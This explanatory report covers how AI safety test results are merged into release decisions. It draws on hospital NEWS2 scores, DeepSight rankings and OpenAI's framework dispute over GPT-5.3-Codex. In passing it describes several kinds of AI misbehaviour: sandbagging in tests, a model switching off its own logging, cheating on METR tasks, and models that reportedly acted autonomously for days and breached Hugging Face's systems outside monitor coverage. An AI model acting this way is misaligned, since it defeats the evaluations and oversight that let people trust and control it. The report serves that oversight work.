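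Engineers can estimate β from records of pumps and valves that failed together. AI developers have no such records, but they can create test cases in which they know the truth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on certain questions. They looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, this method caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model had changed its behaviour only on certain questions. To catch a model that was more cautious on every question, they had to compare it with its own earlier results.

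A company could plant flaws like this in some of its models, run all its tests on them and count how often every test misses the same flaw. The resulting β would probably be too low, because a model that hides its behaviour on its own initiative may do so more skilfully than one instructed to hide it.

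## Whether merging hides the dangerous reading

When one test correctly flags a dangerous model, merging its result with better ones can hide the danger. This is called masking, and it happens because most composite scores allow compensation, which means a good result can offset a bad one.

Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on capability, propensity and oversight, where a higher score means safer. Model C scores 90, 90 and 10, while model D scores 60 on all three. C's average is 63.3 and D's is 60, so C looks slightly safer despite its very low oversight score.

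### How much compensation each formula allows

A company can reduce compensation by replacing the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which multiplies the readings instead of adding them. The harmonic mean, which divides the number of readings by the sum of their reciprocals (1 ÷ each reading), reduces compensation further. The minimum is the lowest reading. The last two columns show how low one reading can be while the score still reaches 60, if all the other readings are 100.

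| Formula | Model C (90, 90, 10) | Model D (60, 60, 60) | Lowest possible reading out of three | Lowest possible reading out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 63.3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 | 21.6 | 1.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 24.5 | 60 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With an equal-weight average, a one-point rise in one reading always offsets a one-point drop in another. With a geometric mean, the rise needed to offset a one-point drop gets larger as the weak reading falls. If one of D's readings drops from 60 to 59, another has to rise by only about one point to keep the score the same. But if C's weak reading drops from 10 to 9, one of its strong readings has to rise from 90 to 100.

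The geometric mean still gives little protection when a score has many inputs. With nine readings, eight perfect ones can offset a ninth that is close to zero.

### Four forms of masking

A bad result can disappear in four ways:

- A strong reading offsets a weak one, as in model C.
- An average over test items hides rare failures. Suppose a model behaves well on 990 routine items but switches off its own logging on all ten items that give it the chance. It still scores 99%. The worst-case view in the index by Emmerson and colleagues can expose some failures of this kind.
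- Coarse bands hide movement within a band. A model that goes from barely reaching OpenAI's High threshold to almost reaching Critical stays in the same band throughout.
- An improvement in one family of measures hides a decline in another between model versions. If a new version's propensity score rises from 70 to 85 while its oversight score falls from 70 to 55, the average stays the same.

### The top-ranked model in DeepSight

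*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) contains a real case much like model C. The paper reports tests of 14 models on nine benchmarks for severe risks, such as deception and deliberate underperformance in tests. Each benchmark score is the percentage of safe results, and the overall score is the average of the nine.

Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but tied for the lowest score on manipulation, which measures how well a model resists attempts to draw it into manipulative behaviour. The geometric mean of the same nine scores gives a very different ranking:

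| Model | Manipulation | Average of nine (rank) | Geometric mean of nine (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.1 | 74.9 (1st) | 51.4 (11th) |
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 73.6 (2nd) | 69.6 (1st) |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3 | 73.1 (3rd) | 68.0 (2nd) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash | 1.1 | 62.2 (13th) | 42.8 (14th) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.1 | 62.1 (14th) | 54.6 (10th) |

Kimi could fail one benchmark almost completely and still come first because each benchmark makes up only a ninth of the average. A fall from 100 to 0 on one benchmark lowers the average by 11.1 points, and Kimi averaged 84.2 on the other eight.

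The manipulation benchmark was hard for every model, with an average score of 18.8 and a best score of 33.3, which partly explains Kimi's result. But GPT-4o passed about 30 times as many items as Kimi, and the overall scores don't show this difference.

The DeepSight results also show how an average can hide changes between versions. The overall scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, differ by only half a point. But GPT-5.2 did better on four benchmarks and worse on the other five, by up to 19 points in either direction. It gained 19 points on a deception benchmark but lost 12 on deliberate underperformance and 10 on manipulation.

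### Hospital early-warning scores

Hospitals have tested merged scores much more thoroughly than AI companies have, because hospitals can check within a day whether a patient got worse. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians (2017) updated as NEWS2. Staff measure breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and give each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, then total the points.

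A single sign contributes at most 3 points, so it can never bring the total to 5, the main threshold for urgent action. NEWS2 therefore has a separate trigger for one extreme sign, as the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets out:

| Result | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 4 | Low | Ward staff respond |
| 3 points on any one sign | Low to medium | Urgent review on the ward |
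| Total of 5 or 6 | Medium | Urgent review |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Urgent or emergency review by a team with critical care skills |

NEWS2 therefore combines a composite score with a disjunctive rule. The College also tells staff to call for help whenever they are worried about a patient, whatever the score.

The National Early Warning Score-2 assigns points in coarse bands. Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) gets 0 points anywhere from 111 to 219, so a patient's pressure can drop from 180 to 115 without changing the total. A patient on oxygen gets 2 points whether they need a little or a lot. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) found that staff on lung wards in Nottingham paid attention to the detail the score leaves out. Among patients on the highest level of oxygen, staff called for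 urgent medical review after 16.0% of observations if the patient had just moved up to that level, and after 4.7% if the level was stable.

### Whether the single-sign trigger is worth the extra alarms

The best-known study, *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015), found that the single-sign trigger adds many alarms but catches few additional emergencies. It analysed 942,887 sets of observations from a hospital trust in Portsmouth and counted how often death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care followed within 24 hours. At the time, staff had to call a doctor only when the total score reached 6, so the single-sign trigger wasn't influencing treatment.

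Calling a doctor when the total reached 5 would have produced 220 calls a day and caught 2.99 emergencies a day. Adding the single-sign trigger would have raised these to 307 calls and 3.08 emergencies, or 40% more calls for 3% more emergencies caught. The benefit looks larger if we count misses, because the share of emergencies missed would have fallen from 6.4% to 3.7%.

Two later studies make the same comparison:

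| Study | Alarms at a total of 5 | Alarms with the single-sign trigger added | Extra alarms for each extra correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 220 a day | 307 a day | about 970 |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 | 21,833 | 402 |
| Baeyens and colleagues | 523 | 879 | about 10 |

*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) used the first score of each day for patients in a Birmingham hospital. A threshold of 5 for the total score caught 268 of 580 emergencies, and adding the single-sign trigger raised that to 288. Lowering the threshold to 4 would have caught 318, with 254 extra alarms for each extra emergency caught. For a hospital that wanted to miss fewer emergencies, lowering the threshold would therefore have worked better than adding the trigger.

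The trigger looks much less burdensome in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025), a study of 511 frail older patients in Belgium. These patients got worse more often, and the researchers also counted urgent treatments, such as antibiotics for an infection, as events. They counted correct alarms, so one patient could account for several. The researchers still recommended against calling a doctor because of one extreme sign alone, and wanted nurses to recheck all the patient's signs immediately instead.

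Jarvis and colleagues also found that a total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 that came from one extreme sign. Patients with an extreme sign were at slightly higher risk than other patients with the same total, but the difference was not statistically significant. Staff may have treated patients with one obvious problem sooner, which would make an extreme sign look less dangerous than it is. Several of the researchers had financial or advisory links to the company behind the hospital's monitoring software, and NEWS derives from that software's score.

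Some evidence favours rules that trigger on a single vital sign. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two approaches in 1,586 emergency patients. The single-sign system was more strongly associated with death than any NEWS2 threshold, though all the rules predicted poorly. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, single-sign alarms gave early warning of 13 of 15 complications after surgery, while nurses' scores with a threshold of 5 caught only 4. However, the single-sign alarms went off about 20 times as often. They also used continuous measurements, so more frequent checking may explain much of the gain.

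A low total doesn't prove safety either. In the Norwegian study *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests*, 75 of the 197 patients who died within a day had a total of 4 or less. The published totals don't show how many of those 75 had one extreme sign, so a single-sign trigger might have caught few of them.

On balance, the hospital evidence favours the total score over the single-sign trigger, at least at the trigger's current threshold. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that a more extreme value of one sign could still justify calling a doctor by itself, and they would look for the value at which the risk matches that of a total of 5.

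### Whether this evidence applies to AI

The hospital result doesn't support averaging AI safety scores, because NEWS2 doesn't allow the kind of compensation that helped model C. A normal vital sign adds 0 points, so a healthy pulse can't cancel out dangerously low blood pressure. An AI company could copy this by giving each measure points for danger and none for safety. Adding tests with reassuring results would then leave the total unchanged, but would improve an average.

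NEWS2 also works well because serious illness tends to disturb several signs at once. A dangerous AI model might show only one bad reading, especially if a common cause has made the other tests look good. In that case, lowering the threshold for the total would work less well than looking at the bad reading itself. A company using an average could stop model C only by requiring a score above 63.3, which would also stop D.

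The consequences of errors also differ between hospitals and AI companies. Pankhurst and colleagues assumed that each alarm takes a clinician an hour, so catching one more emergency with the single-sign trigger takes about 400 hours that would otherwise go to other patients. If missing a dangerous AI model is more than 400 times as bad as a needless investigation, a company could reasonably accept the same trade.

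Hospitals can also correct a mistake quickly. The Portsmouth patients had about 21 sets of observations per stay, so staff who overlooked one warning often had another chance. A company can't recall a model that someone has copied. But it makes only a few release decisions a year, so its staff can investigate every extreme reading without alarm fatigue.

Live monitoring of AI agents is more like monitoring patients on a hospital ward. Monitors check a huge number of actions, the same agent comes up repeatedly, and people can often find out afterwards whether an alarm was correct. A company could use its records of these alarms and outcomes to test, as the hospitals did, whether a total score works better than alarms based on single measures. The case for combining measures is therefore stronger for live monitoring than for release decisions.

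### What each remedy costs

Taking the minimum prevents high scores from offsetting low ones, but it lets the harshest test determine the result. In DeepSight, all 14 models scored lowest on manipulation, so a minimum would rank them on that benchmark alone and ignore the other eight. Like a worst-case score, the minimum also tends to fall as a company adds tests. Suppose a model's true score is 70 on every test, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its lowest score will average about 65.8 with three tests and 62.6 with nine, although the model is equally safe in both cases.

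A geometric mean uses every reading, but when one reading is near zero, a small change in it can move the mean a lot. The manipulation scores in DeepSight are all multiples of 1.11%, which fits a test of 90 items, so Kimi apparently passed one item. If it had passed two, its geometric mean would have risen from 51.4 to 55.5 and its rank from 11th to 10th. If it had passed none, its geometric mean would have been zero and it would have ranked last.

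A company could instead combine the average with a veto, for example by requiring an average of at least 60 but stopping any model with a reading below 30. This rule would stop C and clear D. It would also clear a model with readings of 85, 85 and 31, so developers would have a reason to raise a weak reading to just above 30 and no further.

One noisy reading can also trigger a veto on a safe model. Suppose the floor is 60 and the model again has a true score of 70 on nine tests, with the same random errors. Each score has a 2.3% chance of falling below 60, so the chance that at least one does is 19%. The average of the nine would almost never be below 60.

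The Belgian researchers' recheck solves most of this problem. If a veto requires a second low result on the same test, the chance of wrongly stopping the model falls from 19% to about 0.5%. A model with a true score of 50 on one of the tests would still fail that test twice about 95% of the time. This works only if the errors in the two runs are independent, so the company should use a different grader or fresh test items for the second run. It should also hold the model until the recheck is finished.

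Another option is to let a person decide whether the extreme reading counts. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for English hospitals, does this for patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE's *Evaluating risk* asks for a high-priority review when one sign adds 3 points to a patient's score. If the reviewer decides that infection is the likely cause, staff should raise the patient's risk rating by at least one level. This avoids overreacting to a loose sensor or a long-standing condition, but it depends on the reviewer being right. NICE says it lacks data on how much risk a single 3-point sign carries.

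Staff seem to notice extreme signs. Among the Nottingham patients with a total of 4, staff called for urgent review after 4.7% of observations that included an extreme sign and 0.7% of those that didn't. They may have been using good judgement, or just following the single-sign rule.

The easiest remedy is to publish the lowest component score beside the total. Kimi's result would be reported as "74.9 overall, lowest score 1.1 (manipulation)", and GPT-4o's as "73.6 overall, lowest score 33.3 (manipulation)". Adding the largest decline since the previous version would reveal changes like those between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. This approach discards no information and needs no new weights, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and people who quote the result can leave out the lowest score.

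| Remedy | Result for model C | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | The harshest or noisiest test decides |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | Small errors near zero matter too much |
| Veto below 30 | Stopped | One wrong reading can stop a safe model |
| Worst component beside the average | 63.3, lowest 10 | Nobody has to act on it |

A veto with a recheck is probably the best of these for a release decision, because the company has to respond to an extreme reading, but that reading doesn't determine every comparison between models. The company can still publish the average and the worst component.

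None of these remedies helps if the masking happened within a single reading, before the readings were combined. The model that switches off its logging on ten items out of 1,000 scores 99 on that component, which would pass any sensible floor. To catch it, the company has to apply the veto to individual items, so that one confirmed case of a model switching off its logging stops the release.

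## When a measure is missing or disputed

A veto needs a result to act on. Sometimes a company has no result because nobody has invented a good test, the test broke, or the launch date arrived before the test was done, or it has a result that experts interpret in different ways. Every method of combining measures has a default way of handling gaps, and a company that hasn't planned for them may not notice what it is.

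### What each method does with a blank

Suppose the company in the running example has readings of capability and propensity but none of oversight. Each of the two remaining measures still flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Method | What it does with the blank | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive rule | Ignores it | Misses 4% of dangerous models instead of 0.8% |
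| Two-of-three rule | Needs both remaining readings to cross | Catches 64% of dangerous models instead of 90% |
| Conjunctive rule | Can't trigger | Catches none instead of 51% |
| Composite score | Shares the missing weight among the other readings | A model's score can rise |
| Dashboard | Shows a gap | Depends on the people looking at it |
| Bayesian model | Falls back on its prior for the missing factor | Two silent readings leave a 0.10% chance of danger, while three would leave 0.02% |

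The stricter version of the disjunctive rule, mentioned at the start, stops a model if any safeguard "is not shown", so it would stop every model with a blank entry.

The composite score has the worst default when a measure is missing. Model C, which scored 90 on capability, 90 on propensity and 10 on oversight, has an average of 63.3. If the company never tests oversight and averages the other two, C scores 90, almost 27 points higher. Filling the gap with other models' average oversight score helps only a little. If that average is 70, C scores 83.3.

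A dashboard at least shows that a measure is missing. But a committee that sees good results on the other measures may assume that the missing result would have been good too.

The Bayesian default of ignoring a missing reading is reasonable if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. If the two are related, statisticians call the data "missing not at random". Suppose staff tend to skip tests they expect to go badly, so that the oversight reading is missing for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A missing reading then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the chance of danger after two readings that raised no alarm is 0.30% instead of 0.10%. A Bayesian model can allow for this, but only if someone builds into it the reason readings go missing.

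### Two ways to read OpenAI's rules

A dispute about one of OpenAI's models shows how much can depend on a missing measure. In April 2025 OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which includes a table of what the company will do once a model has High capability in cybersecurity. One requirement is that OpenAI have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale, in case the model acts against its developers' intentions. The table lists no further condition for this requirement.

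In the adjoining column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that models able to get around its technical restrictions could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack without a person directing them.

OpenAI classified long-range autonomy as one of five "Research Categories" rather than as a fully tracked category. Research Categories either needed more work before anyone could measure them rigorously or posed no direct risk but might weaken other safeguards. OpenAI said its account of how autonomy could lead to harm was not yet mature enough for full tracking.

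OpenAI may require misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy. Its entry for long-range autonomy supports the second reading, because it lists a report on these safeguards as a potential response if a model also has High capability in any tracked category. But that entry also covers biology and AI research, for which the main table doesn't include misalignment safeguards.

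The other passage supports the first reading. OpenAI lists five claims that could show it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model, one of which is that the model can't act autonomously. If the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever use that claim. The first reading therefore fits somewhat better, but the text doesn't settle the matter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the safeguards and called it unclear whether autonomy is also needed.

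The two readings matter most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is:

| Long-range autonomy | If High cyber capability is enough | If autonomy is also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be present | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Shown to be absent | Required, but OpenAI can meet the requirement by citing the lack of autonomy | Not required |
| Unknown | Required | Not required |

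On the first reading, OpenAI has to show that a model isn't autonomous. On the second, someone else has to show that it is.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out.

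OpenAI tested its models on three skills: finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, carrying out a whole attack in a simulated network, and doing such things consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, because the tests were easier than attacks on well-defended targets.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the accusation could have legal consequences. Since January, California's SB 53 law had required large AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, with penalties that could reach millions of dollars. The state's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

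OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure it indirectly, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was still working on better tests.

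Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rules before the release.

In this one release, OpenAI treated doubt about cyber capability, but not doubt about autonomy, as a reason for safeguards. One defence is that the model had passed every cyber test, whereas its autonomy results were low. "Cannot rule out" therefore had a narrower meaning than "unknown", because OpenAI applied it to a result that was high but inconclusive.

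The defence depends on how good the proxies were. Suppose there was an even chance, before testing, that the model had long-range autonomy. If the proxies together were as good as one reading in the running example, a low result would reduce that chance to 18%. If they detected only half of autonomous models, it would still be 36%. OpenAI's experts may have had other evidence that justified more confidence, but under the framework, a single round of capability testing counts as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it can't rule an ability out.

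### The July incident and the unfinished revision

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI models acted autonomously for days and breached Hugging Face's systems during internal evaluations in July 2026. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover those evaluations.

The incident involved newer models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about that model. But it did remove OpenAI's argument for leaving the safeguards off the newer ones. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*, Nolan (2026) notes that operating independently for days would seem to meet the autonomy condition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now.

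Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but conceded that the wording was open to dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the incident met that condition. OpenAI did not answer the question when Nolan asked, and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

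Clearer wording would prevent at least some of these arguments. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the new version would bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. In September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

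OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by the end of November. The nine posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated specification of how models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI has tightened its practice since the incident, but it has apparently not yet rewritten the sentence that caused the February dispute, so the same dispute could arise over the next model.

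### One test with three results

A company can also have a measurement that people dispute. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work alone, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

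OpenAI's framework gives no number for long-range autonomy. Suppose it required misalignment safeguards for any model with High cyber capability and a time horizon above 24 hours. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, so the outcome would depend on the time horizon alone. The rule would trigger at 71 or 270 hours, but not at 11.3 hours. A 10-hour threshold would trigger it on all three figures, and a 100-hour threshold only on the highest.

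The disagreement is about how to count attempts in which the model cheats, so running the same test again wouldn't settle it. Suppose a model completes 40 out of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the testers leave out the attempts where it cheated. A rule with a threshold of 50% would trigger on two of these three rates.

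Counting cheating as failure is reasonable, since a model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But then the more a model cheats, the less capable, and so less dangerous, it looks. A company that scores cheating this way should also record it as evidence of the model's propensity to misbehave, because otherwise its only effect is to lower the estimate of danger.

When a model refuses to answer a question in a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the testers don't learn whether it knew the answer. OpenAI counts refusals and deliberately safe answers as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model that refuses more doesn't appear less capable. On one such test, GPT-5.3-Codex gave these responses 8.3% of the time, compared with 30% for another recent model.

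OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex was consistent at cyberattacks using a benchmark of 40 challenges, but ran only 34 of them because of technical problems. The model scored 90% on those. Its score on all 40 would have been between 76.5%, if it had failed the other six, and 91.5%, if it had solved them. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87%, and OpenAI had judged it not consistent enough to be rated High. The gap between the two models is about one challenge, so the six missing ones could easily have mattered. Publishing the range of possible scores would let readers see this.

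If people can't agree on the scoring, a company can act when at least one reasonable method puts the result over the threshold. This extends the "cannot rule out" policy from inconclusive results to disputed ones. Alternatively, the company can commit to one method before the test, when nobody knows which methods will put the model below the threshold.

### Counting a blank as crossed

The most cautious way to handle a missing measure is to treat it as if it had crossed its threshold. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it had treated models as having reached a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It gave this as an example of its safety margins, and didn't promise to do it every time.

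The main objection to treating a missing measure as a failed one is that every unmeasured quantity becomes a reason to halt. If a company tracks ten quantities under a disjunctive rule, and each is missing for one model in ten, independently of the others, missing values alone would stop 65% of its models. Critics could also keep naming new quantities that nobody has measured.

The objection is more serious for some rules than for others. In the next table, each of the three readings in the running example is missing for 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones.

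| Rule | Dangerous models caught if blanks are ignored | Dangerous models caught if blanks count as crossed | Safe models stopped if blanks are ignored | Safe models stopped if blanks count as crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 97.8% | 99.4% | 24.6% | 46.9% |
| Two of three | 80.9% | 91.4% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| All three | 37.3% | 55.1% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

Under the disjunctive rule, which triggers action if any reading crosses its threshold, counting missing readings as crossed nearly doubles the number of safe models stopped and catches few extra dangerous ones. The policy works better under the more lenient conjunctive rule, which triggers action only if every reading crosses. There it catches many more dangerous models and still stops fewer than 1% of safe ones, because a missing reading can trigger action only if all the others have crossed or are missing too.

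OpenAI read the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex as requiring both High cybersecurity capability and autonomy. On that reading, counting autonomy as crossed would have been a fairly small burden. It would have had an effect only if the model was also High in cybersecurity, and would then have required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, not a halt. The objection to counting a threshold as crossed is much stronger at the Critical level, where the prescribed response is to stop development. Even there, OpenAI took a middle course with Astra in August by letting work continue if it met the company's stricter security requirements.

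If a company counts a missing measure as the worst result, staff have a reason to run tests they would rather avoid, because they gain nothing by leaving a result blank. The company can limit this policy to a published list of measures so that a critic can't stop a model by inventing a new one.

### Measuring first

A second policy is to block the next stage of work until the measurement is made, without assuming that the result will be bad. In its November policy statement, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from internal use to release. Its September guidelines would also require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue.

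Requiring the missing measurement before making a decision is the best policy when a good test exists and nobody has run it. The policy is much harder to apply to long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no definitive test. Without one, a company has to wait, perhaps for a long time, or accept a proxy. An unvalidated proxy can be worse than no measurement, because it makes the problem look solved.

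A launch deadline can add to the danger that tests miss something. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI has rushed tests to avoid delaying a launch. It proposes a safety buffer, a cautious allowance that the company adds to its test results for what better methods might draw out of the model. A buffer covers some of what a hurried test misses, but somebody still has to decide how large it should be.

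The Preparedness Framework covers sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would in real conditions. OpenAI may respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else by using a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. This is a sensible combination of two policies, measuring if possible and assuming the worst plausible value if not.

### Letting old readings expire

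A third policy gives every reading an expiry date. A reading can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people find better tools and instructions for using it. OpenAI's framework mostly ties expiry to events. OpenAI tests a model again if a change, such as letting users retrain the model or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), means the old report no longer reasonably applies. Someone has to notice that the change is significant, which is easy with a release of weights but harder with a series of small improvements to the software around the model.

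A date doesn't depend on anyone noticing. It should come sooner for readings close to their threshold. If better tools double a model's time horizon every D months, a reading of x hours will reach a threshold of T hours after

D × log₂(T ÷ x) months

Suppose D is 12, an invented figure, and the threshold is again 24 hours. A reading of 6 hours would last for two years and a reading of 20 hours for about three months. Even METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would expire after about 13 months. The real value is uncertain and could change quickly, so a company should choose a low value for D.

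A company that sets expiry dates for its measurements still has to decide how to treat a missing result once one expires. For long-range autonomy, it could assume the threshold has been crossed until someone produces a test that outside experts accept. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and could have dropped them once it had good evidence that the model couldn't act alone for long.
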